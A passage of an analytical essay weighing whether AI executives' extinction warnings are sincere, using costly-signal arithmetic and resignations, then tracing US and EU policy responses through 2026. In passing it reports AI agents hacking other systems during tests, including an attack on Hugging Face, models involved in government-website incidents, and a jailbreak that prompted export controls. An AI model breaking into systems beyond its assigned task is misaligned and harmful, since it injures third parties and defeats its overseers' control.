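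Alexander also cites well-known individuals, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's models. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and put the chance that it would destroy humanity between 10 and 50 per cent. Bengio turned to campaigning the same year. Paul Christiano, whom Alexander lists among those who left the industry, is a less clear example because he now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

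### What the leaders said before they had companies

Amodei talked about the danger of AI years before he co-founded Anthropic, which is evidence against the claim that executives invented it to help their companies. Alexander found a 62-page transcript from October 2013 in which Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. Amodei did not work in technology at the time. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared a race in which companies neglected safety and that he hoped to get them to cooperate.

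According to The New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, Amodei hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, that year to work on ethics and policy. Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI developers might form a coalition to avoid a dangerous race. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman kept returning to another question, "How do we win?" The leaders of one company can therefore have quite different motives, and evidence about Amodei's is little help in judging Brockman's.

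Altman also warned of the danger months before OpenAI's launch. In February 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he predicted that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but added that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

These statements count heavily against the idea that Altman and Amodei made up the danger for commercial reasons. They are weaker evidence about why the two men repeat the warnings now, since someone can hold a belief for years and start to emphasise it when it becomes useful. But Lovely found in December 2024 that both had become more optimistic as their companies grew. Altman said in November 2023 that he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. Amodei's October 2024 essay was mostly about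 how good a world with AI could be.

The change counts against the claim that the warnings are marketing. Both companies needed enormous sums from investors in those years, so if fear attracted money, their leaders had a strong reason to sound more alarmed. The return of dire warnings in 2026 is harder to interpret because it coincided with both a series of alarming incidents and preparations to sell shares.

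### Leaders who play the risk down

Most of the technology industry has never talked much about extinction from AI. When Lovely wrote, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Musk was the only current leader of a big technology company to have said explicitly that AI threatened human existence. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea "overhyped", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving soon. Jensen Huang had compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it.

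Lovely argues that if such warnings served the industry, more of its leaders would give them. This is a good reply to anyone who suspects the whole industry of colluding. It is less effective against Karpf, whose argument is about one leading company, because companies have different interests and a warning that helps Anthropic may hurt Nvidia.

Executives who play down AI risk also have interests to protect, so their reassurances deserve the same suspicion as warnings. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, and a slowdown would mean fewer orders for its chips. Zuckerberg has disliked warnings since at least 2014, when he invited Musk to a meeting and asked him to tone his down. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, which Lovely cites, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do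 harm with AI. The book directly reports a commercial and political motive, and critics of the warnings have no evidence quite as specific about Amodei's motives.

Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, was a researcher at Facebook at the time and attended the meeting to support Zuckerberg. He became one of the most prominent people to accuse AI executives of spreading fear to capture regulators. Alexander notes that LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. David Sacks, who dismisses calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", is a venture capitalist as well as an adviser to President Trump. Their business interests don't make LeCun or Sacks wrong, but anyone who rejects Amodei's warnings because he runs an AI company has to reject LeCun's reassurances too.

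### Costly signals

Since both sides have interests, statements alone can't settle who is sincere. A costly signal is better evidence. It is a statement or act that reveals belief because it would be too expensive for someone who did not hold the belief. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They describe four kinds of cost:

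- A company can tie its own hands with a public promise that it would be embarrassing to break.
- It can sink money into something at the start, such as testing facilities.
- It can take on "installment costs", which it has to keep paying later.
- It can accept a cost now that it may recover, for instance by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

"Decoding Intentions" cites Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude until another company had released a similar product as an example of an installment cost. Anthropic gave up revenue and publicity for as long as it waited, and it avoided adding to the rush that followed ChatGPT. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor of the company she helped to oversee.

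*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds a test, "fakeability", which is how easily a company could send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to represent. Holding back a model is hard to fake if the model is ready and customers want it, but easier if the company still has work to do or lacks the computing power to serve everyone. In at least one respect, Anthropic gave up less by restricting Mythos Preview than by delaying the first Claude, because selected partners could use Mythos Preview and their interest made news.

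A costly act can be much stronger evidence of sincerity than a warning, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 leaders sincerely fear a catastrophe and 500 don't. If 80 per cent of the sincere leaders and 40 per cent of the others give warnings, 400 of the 600 leaders who warn are sincere. That is 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent of all leaders. Now suppose that 30 per cent of the sincere leaders but only 3 per cent of the others take some costly step to reduce the risk. Of the 165 leaders who take it, 150 are sincere, or 91 per cent.

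| What the leader does | Sincere leaders who do it | Insincere leaders who do it | Chance that the leader is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a warning | 80 per cent | 40 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Gives a warning when it helps to sell shares | 80 per cent | 70 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Takes a costly step | 30 per cent | 3 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Takes no costly step | 70 per cent | 97 per cent | 42 per cent |

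A costly step is good evidence of sincerity because sincere leaders are ten times as likely as insincere ones to take it. Most sincere leaders still don't take one, so failing to do so lowers the chance that a leader is sincere only from 50 to 42 per cent.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon made a sacrifice by resigning from Anthropic, and outsiders can partly measure it. The 27-year-old researcher announced his resignation in a series of posts on X on 8 September 2026, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

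Coxon expected people to suspect that the warnings were publicity, and insisted that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, they understate their worries in public, whereas the accusation of marketing implies that they exaggerate them.

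Alexander writes that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, gives no amount but reports that Coxon left after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he kept a financial interest in the industry, but his posts attacked OpenAI too, so they were probably not meant to raise its value.

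The calculation for leaders also applies to employees, though very few resign in protest. If 1 per cent of the employees who fear a catastrophe resign publicly and 0.1 per cent of the others do, the ratio is again ten to one, and a resignation raises the probability that an employee is sincere from 50 to 91 per cent. A colleague's decision to stay is almost no evidence either way, because 99 per cent of the fearful and 99.9 per cent of the others stay. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is similar evidence, with a clearer financial cost. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and Alexander says this refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares.

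Making a sacrifice for a belief is good evidence that a person holds it, but much weaker evidence that it is true. Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought people at Anthropic were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify going ahead. He had little to gain by inventing his account of what executives say in private, though four months is a short time to get to know a company's leaders.

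A reply from inside Anthropic supports part of what Coxon said. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Saying this in public risked annoying his employer, so Hubinger's reply is also modest evidence of sincerity.

Amodei also said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". This required much less sacrifice from a chief executive, and agreeing with a popular critic is often the easiest way to respond. The Associated Press reported that the companies saw Coxon's post as a chance to draw attention to their own safety work.

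### Warnings before a share sale

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders called for a slowdown. Rolfes told the Associated Press that the calls seemed intended to win over investors before the share sales, and before midterm elections that might bring in politicians who were keener on regulation. If so, insincere leaders had more reason than usual to warn of risks. In the table, when the proportion of insincere leaders who give a warning rises from 40 to 70 per cent, the chance that a leader who gives one is sincere falls from 67 to 53 per cent, so a warning is hardly any evidence of sincerity.

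But investors might also dislike warnings, because a frightened government could restrict the company's products. If only 10 per cent of insincere leaders would take that risk, a warning would raise the chance that a leader is sincere to 89 per cent. Neither company's shares were trading publicly in September 2026, so share prices could not show how investors had reacted. Rolfes's view is an informed opinion about motive, not a measurement of it.

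A risk warning in a prospectus is almost no evidence of sincerity, because companies that sell shares have to list the risks to their business, and their lawyers will include a catastrophe whether or not the chief executive believes it could happen. In his September essay, Amodei went further and asked for limits on the growth of AI capabilities, which few executives would want to discuss just before selling shares in a company that expects to grow. Anthropic would have risked more by offering to slow down alone, because it would keep its position if every developer slowed down by the same amount.

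Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, which is true and makes the timing less suspicious. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to the company's recent pause in training. That pause and the delay to Anthropic's next model are better evidence of sincerity than a speech, though outsiders can't measure how much either company gave up.

### Why believers might keep building

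Many people find a simpler argument persuasive, that anyone who really believed AI might kill everybody would stop building it. In *Anthropic Is at War With Itself*, Wong (2026) described Anthropic as a company that shouts about AI's dangers but "can't quite bring itself to slow down". The argument assumes that people who believe in a danger want to prevent it and think stopping would help.

Leaders who believe AI could cause a catastrophe may not want to prevent it, and those who do may still keep building AI. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly thinks that AI could replace humanity and has dismissed efforts to prevent this as "speciesist". If so, he believes the risk is real but sees no reason to stop. Amodei does want to prevent a disaster but thinks his company makes one less likely. For a leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if the company withdraws and 18 per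 cent if it stays, staying is the better choice, even though an 18 per cent chance is horrifying.

Nobody can measure the two percentage points. If the company's presence speeds up the race, the risk might be 21 per cent, and staying would make matters worse. A leader has to guess, and the guess that favours staying also brings wealth and influence. People are good at believing what suits them, so self-deception seems a more likely explanation than lying. It would also be harder to detect, because a leader who has talked himself into staying would be sincere.

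Some people who believe AI is dangerous do stop working at AI companies, as Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon did. If people who think that building AI makes a catastrophe more likely tend to leave, the companies will increasingly consist of people who think it makes one less likely, or who don't believe in the danger. Staying at an AI company is therefore weak evidence that someone's warnings are insincere, but the fact that those who stay agree with each other is also weak evidence that continuing the work is wise.

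After Coxon resigned, the blogger paddo observed in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that Amodei had agreed with his former employee and then published a plan to keep building. Paddo concluded that their disagreement "was never about the facts", which seems at least largely right. Coxon and Amodei both thought the danger was real, but they disagreed about whether a company could responsibly take part in creating it.

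### Sincerity and authority

Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, and that the same can't be said of Altman or Musk. But Karpf doesn't think this gives Amodei any right to decide how society should deal with AI. He thinks good intentions change under commercial pressure, and advises taking Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

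Governments need to investigate the danger even if Amodei is insincere, because Hinton, Bengio and many other researchers have given similar warnings. If he is sincere, his warning is another reason to investigate, but not a reason to let Anthropic write the rules. Chief executives know things about unreleased models that people outside their companies don't, so regulators have good reason to question them and demand evidence, which they can do without letting the executives make the decisions.

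In November 2026 the leaders also began to argue about whether people should ever hand decisions to AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to do this and thought it should in many cases. The article also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-or-death decisions. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, both said people should stay in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

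Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to give up their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that carries out a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The dispute is poor evidence of what any of these leaders believes. Altman and Wang compete with Anthropic and had nothing to lose by saying that people should stay in control. Amodei had an equally obvious reason to reject an unpopular view. His distinction is reasonable for cars and parliaments, but many decisions fall between the two. An AI system that decides which patients get a hospital bed is both carrying out a task and exercising power over people who never agreed to it. On Karpf's argument, the companies that sell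 such systems shouldn't decide which tasks the systems may take over, however sincere their leaders are.

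## How policymakers have responded to what AI leaders say

Sam Altman gave nearly opposite advice about regulating AI at two Senate hearings. On 16 May 2023, he asked for a new federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke a company's licence if it broke the safety rules. On 8 May 2025, he said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Governments' actions after each hearing give a first indication of how much a leader's statements influence policy.

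### Altman's two hearings

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senators who led the first hearing, published an outline of a licensing law that September, but Congress never passed one. In 2024, a Senate working group recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but this also had little effect, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

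The White House did more. When it announced the companies' voluntary commitments in July 2023, it also promised an executive order and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, AGORA, 2023). President Biden signed the order on 30 October, five and a half months after Altman's testimony (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023). It instructed companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release, but did not require them to get a licence. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, on the first day of his second term.

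The second hearing seems to have gone better for Altman, since Congress imposed no approval requirement, but his testimony may not be the reason. Congress can grant a request to do nothing much more easily, and it usually passes no law anyway, so when a leader opposes a law and none follows, the leader may not have persuaded anyone. Altman's testimony also can't have caused the end of the testing rules, because Trump had ended them almost four months before Altman spoke.

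AI companies failed to get Congress to restrain state AI laws. OpenAI, Meta, Google and IBM were all urging Washington to adopt national rules that would do so, according to a Politico report that Lawfare quotes. The House voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. California passed SB 53 that autumn, and New York and Illinois later passed their own laws. These state laws mainly concern disclosure and auditing, and none requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

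### What changed the administration's mind

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took the same view. Yet by May 2026 the Trump administration was discussing a formal government review of new models before release, similar to the Biden order it had revoked.

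Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials that spring. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to about 120. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation review their models early. Platformer's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but most of these events are public.

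Amodei's long essay in January 2026 had far less effect on the administration than his statements in April. His message was much the same, but by April there was a model that officials could try for themselves. The National Security Agency was soon using it to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

Anthropic's words still mattered. The company had described what Mythos could do and held it back, so officials knew where to look. Officials seem to find a warning much more useful when they can check it with their own experts than when they have to take it on trust.

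### Amodei's request for aircraft-style testing

In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for much stricter rules than Anthropic had previously supported. He wanted the government to regulate advanced models the way it regulates aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires technical testing of a new aircraft and can ground it if it isn't safe.

Under Amodei's plan, a qualified third party would have to test models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. They would assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if the results showed that any of these risks was unacceptable. The process would also need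 protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Amodei said Anthropic had asked for less regulation before because, in 2023 and 2024, it wasn't clear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He thought a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, which would provide evidence to guide stricter laws later. By June 2026, he thought the risks had become definite enough to regulate directly.

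The argument for waiting until the danger is clear is reasonable, but legislators who follow it start a slow process late. Amodei himself worried that the government's first steps were at least a year behind the technology. Legislators who wait also depend on the companies to tell them when to act, because the companies see new models first. Altman's 2023 proposal would have created the agency before anyone needed it, though the agency might well have tested for the wrong things.

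### The order against Fable 5

The US government did stop a release that June, by a different route. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter telling it to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

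The immediate cause was the jailbreak Amazon's researchers had found. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence, and described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it.

Anthropic obeyed the order by suspending both models for everyone, but it had two objections. One was that the order set too strict a standard for recalling a model. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic thought every company's models were vulnerable to narrower ones. If one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, it argued, no developer could release anything new.

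Anthropic's other objection was to the procedure. It repeated that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this order met none of those principles.

Anthropic had asked for regulation and complained when it arrived, but this was not clearly hypocritical, because Amodei's plan required an independent assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions, and the letter offered neither. However, a company can find fault with the procedure behind almost any order that costs it money, and aviation regulators sometimes have to ground a plane before they fully understand what is wrong with it. There has not been an order that followed Anthropic's preferred process and still hurt its business, which would be a better test of its position.

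Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem. They exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreigners, so the order was based on users' nationality, even though an American could have used the same jailbreak.

Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days. By then Anthropic had built its new system for detecting jailbreaks and made several promises. Fortune (2026) reports that it would let federal authorities test its frontier models for weaknesses before release, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It would also tell the government about malicious activity, according to a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The administration thus obtained, without a new law, the kind of early access that Amodei had wanted Congress to require. But the arrangement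 covered only one company, and the next administration could drop it.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while the controls on Fable were still in force, OpenAI began the staged release of GPT-5.6 that the government had requested. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reports that 20 partners got early access. The government was again reportedly worried about hacking. OpenAI had told officials about the model's abilities before the launch, so this time they acted in response to a briefing rather than an incident.

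OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it didn't believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. The company went along with the request because it saw this as the quickest way to a wide release, which came thirteen days later. It also said that the model had found flaws in web browsers during tests but hadn't turned them into a complete working attack.

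OpenAI's reaction was much closer to what Altman had told the Senate in 2025 than to what he had said in 2023. The government had formally only made a request, but it came two weeks after the order against Anthropic, and OpenAI had good reason to expect something worse if it refused.

Both companies afterwards asked for a predictable procedure for future releases. The episodes may therefore have increased their support for a law, because a company that expects officials to intervene anyway has more to gain from written rules than one that expects to be left alone.

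### The September warnings in Washington

When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, with support from several rivals, the first official reaction was hostile. Two days later Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), and dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News. Vance said AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them". TechRadar's opinion piece *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* added that none of the leaders had named a model that would arrive later because of their new caution. That was a fair complaint in September, though Anthropic and OpenAI later delayed models.

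Democrats wanted a stronger response. House Democrats met privately to discuss AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing with experts. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, largely deferred to the White House. But Hawley, also a Republican, had just opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

Congress had not agreed on a bill. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year". *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that some senators were negotiating across party lines in the Commerce Committee, and that OpenAI was the company most supportive of those talks.

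Legislators mostly attributed the lack of AI legislation to Congress's general difficulty in acting, rather than to doubts about the warnings. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive. Rick Scott, a Republican, asked why anyone expected Congress to deal with AI when it hadn't even passed a budget. If they are right, even a completely convincing warning might not produce a law, so the lack of one is poor evidence that legislators ignored what they heard. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) had made a similar point in April, noting that Congress had also stalled on privacy and social media.

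The administration was sometimes an obstacle too. In April, Mills reported that White House officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to change AI bills. Some people familiar with the talks saw this as an attempt to get the bills weakened or abandoned.

During the autumn Trump stopped denying the risk from AI, but he didn't accept the remedy that the company leaders proposed. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

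Several things could explain Trump's softer tone. Between the "hoax" remark and the task force, reporters revealed more about OpenAI's ignored warnings, Trump met the company leaders, and an election approached with voters angry about data centres. We can't tell from Trump's public statements which of these changed his tone.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia met Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump also ordered the government that day to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called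 the accord "morally binding", meaning no court can enforce it.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" and gave Trump the credit. The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

The accord is the best evidence from 2026 that leaders' statements can influence policy, because its content resembles what they had just proposed. Amodei and Altman had both promised outside evaluators earlier that month, and the accord extended a version of that promise to four more companies. It left out the proposal that would have burdened the industry most, a limit on how fast capabilities grow. Because the government adopted the parts that companies would accept without a law, it is hard to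 say whether it followed the leaders' advice or recorded what the companies were already willing to do.

It also resembled the White House commitments of July 2023. In both cases the companies' leaders had warned of grave danger a few weeks or months earlier, and the White House responded by getting promises from the companies that it couldn't enforce. The companies kept their 2023 promises unevenly, which is a reason to expect little from the new ones unless somebody checks that they're kept.

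### Irritation in both parties

By late October the leaders' warnings had become a political problem for them. For *Washington's message to AI execs* (Axios, 24 October), Curi (2026) interviewed lawmakers and White House advisers who wished the executives would talk less and build their products safely. Lawmakers complained that the executives alternated between promising prosperity and talking of doom, sometimes in the same appearance.

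John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, objected to Altman's suggestion that the world should accept some bad things in return for the technology's benefits. "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe," Khanna said. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei to complain about "panic-inducing commentary". Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money and its data centres.

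These politicians are irritated by AI executives but want different things from them, so their shared irritation is a weak basis for a bill. Moreno thinks Amodei frightens people too much, whereas Khanna thinks Altman is too relaxed about harm. A leader who took Moreno's advice and stopped giving warnings would do nothing to satisfy Khanna.

Officials also complained that Amodei attended the meeting with Trump in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews. AI companies said that the government's process for reporting incidents was unclear.

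A delay while staff establish the facts is normal. But Amodei had been asking governments to require prompt reports of this kind of incident, and the disclosure came after a safety agreement was signed. Officials who discover such a gap will probably give less weight to the next warning, even if it is accurate.

Interviews like Curi's show that some legislators distrust the leaders, but not how many. Politicians choose their words for an audience, and reporters quote the most striking remarks. A confidential survey of members and their staff would be much better evidence, especially if it had separate questions on whether they believed the leaders' claims about risk and whether they trusted the leaders' proposals. A senator could easily believe the claims but distrust the proposals. Legislators who criticise executives in public may still rely on company staff to explain a bill's technical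 details.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The suspicion grew on 16 October, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

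| | Amodei's June essay | The draft that leaked in October |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises and inspects | Evaluators without a licence |
| When the government can block a model | When it finds an unacceptable risk, in light of an outside assessment | When it shows a court that catastrophic risk is imminent |

The requirement to go to court has a plausible purpose. An independent judge would provide the protection against arbitrary decisions that Amodei had asked for in June, before Anthropic faced a decision it considered arbitrary. But "imminent" is a very demanding standard for a new model. Testers might find that a model could help people build a weapon but be unable to show that anyone was about to use it. An aviation regulator can refuse to certify a design without proving that a plane is about to crash.

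Critics also attacked the bill's definition of a catastrophe, which required at least 50 deaths, although California and other states already define AI catastrophes partly by the number of deaths. The dispute about state laws was more substantial. The draft would have overridden, or preempted, some of them, and Anthropic had opposed preemption unless Congress also passed rigorous federal rules. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

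Preemption divides Congress as well. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which doesn't. If Congress required an audit every two years, Illinois could keep its yearly audits under a floor but not under a ceiling. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would keep stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its full text hadn't appeared by the end of the month.

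OpenAI faces similar doubts. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's RAISE Act, called OpenAI's policy proposals vague and said that the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating. He lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026 after political groups on both sides of the regulation debate spent heavily on the race. A study of speeches and essays alone would miss less visible influences on legislators, such as donations and private meetings.

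### Investigations in the United States and Europe

Officials could act more quickly under existing laws than through new ones. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry it had begun that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

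The FTC is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices. It may be unlawful for executives to tell customers that a model is safe when their staff know otherwise. In this respect, reassurance is legally riskier than a warning, though a warning can also be risky if it shows that the company knew about a danger and sold the product anyway.

In Europe, the inquiries fall under a law written for AI. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked other systems during tests. Since 2 August 2026, the law has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption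 covers such tests, so the Commission may lack power over these incidents.

Incidents clearly prompted the European plans and at least part of the American inquiry. The European Union already had a law to enforce when the incidents happened, because it had adopted its AI Act in 2024, when the risks were much less definite. This is an argument against waiting for clear evidence before legislating, although the doubt about research shows how an early law can miss the form a danger eventually takes.

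### Rivalry with China

Competition with China has mostly weakened the effect of the warnings. In 2025, Altman cited America's lead when he opposed requiring approval before release, and Trump attached a similar condition to guardrails in November 2026. Officials who believe China will continue at full speed can accept everything Amodei says about the danger and still refuse to slow down.

Around the time of the accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

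Rivalry can also lead to stricter rules. Officials who regard a model's hacking abilities as a national asset have a reason to control who uses it, as they did with Fable and Mythos. Keeping a model away from foreigners only sometimes makes it safe, and such rules do little about a model that escapes from an American test.

### The Kill Switch Act and the problem of timing

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said its models had attacked Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu (a Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (a Republican) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The incident seems to have moved legislators to act when years of warnings had not.

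The bill would require large developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Systems offered to others are covered only if they also earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a shutdown in an emergency. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

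Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face break-in when they introduced their bill, but they had drafted it before the break-in was public. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the draft is dated 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as responsible on 21 July.

The bill's text didn't change to address the incident either. Companies would have to report an event only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began during a test. The bill also applies to systems that a company offers to other people, but OpenAI hadn't released the main model in the attack. A shutdown switch wouldn't have helped much by itself, since OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any time but didn't know for about a week that it needed to. The incident probably gave the bill publicity and urgency,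 but it doesn't seem to have affected the bill's contents.

A comparison with the warnings also needs to count the same thing on both sides, because a single member of Congress can introduce a bill on any day, but it must pass both chambers and usually get the president's approval to become law.

| Starting point | What officials did next | Time between them | Force of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
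| Altman asks for licensing, 16 May 2023 | Biden's executive order | 167 days | Binding until Trump revoked it |
| Altman asks for licensing, 16 May 2023 | Federal licensing law | None after three and a half years | None |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Export controls | 3 days | Binding for 18 days |
| OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face attack, 21 July 2026 | Introduction of the Kill Switch Act | 2 days | None unless Congress passes it |
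| Amodei asks for a slowdown, 12 September 2026 | White House accord | 17 days | Voluntary |

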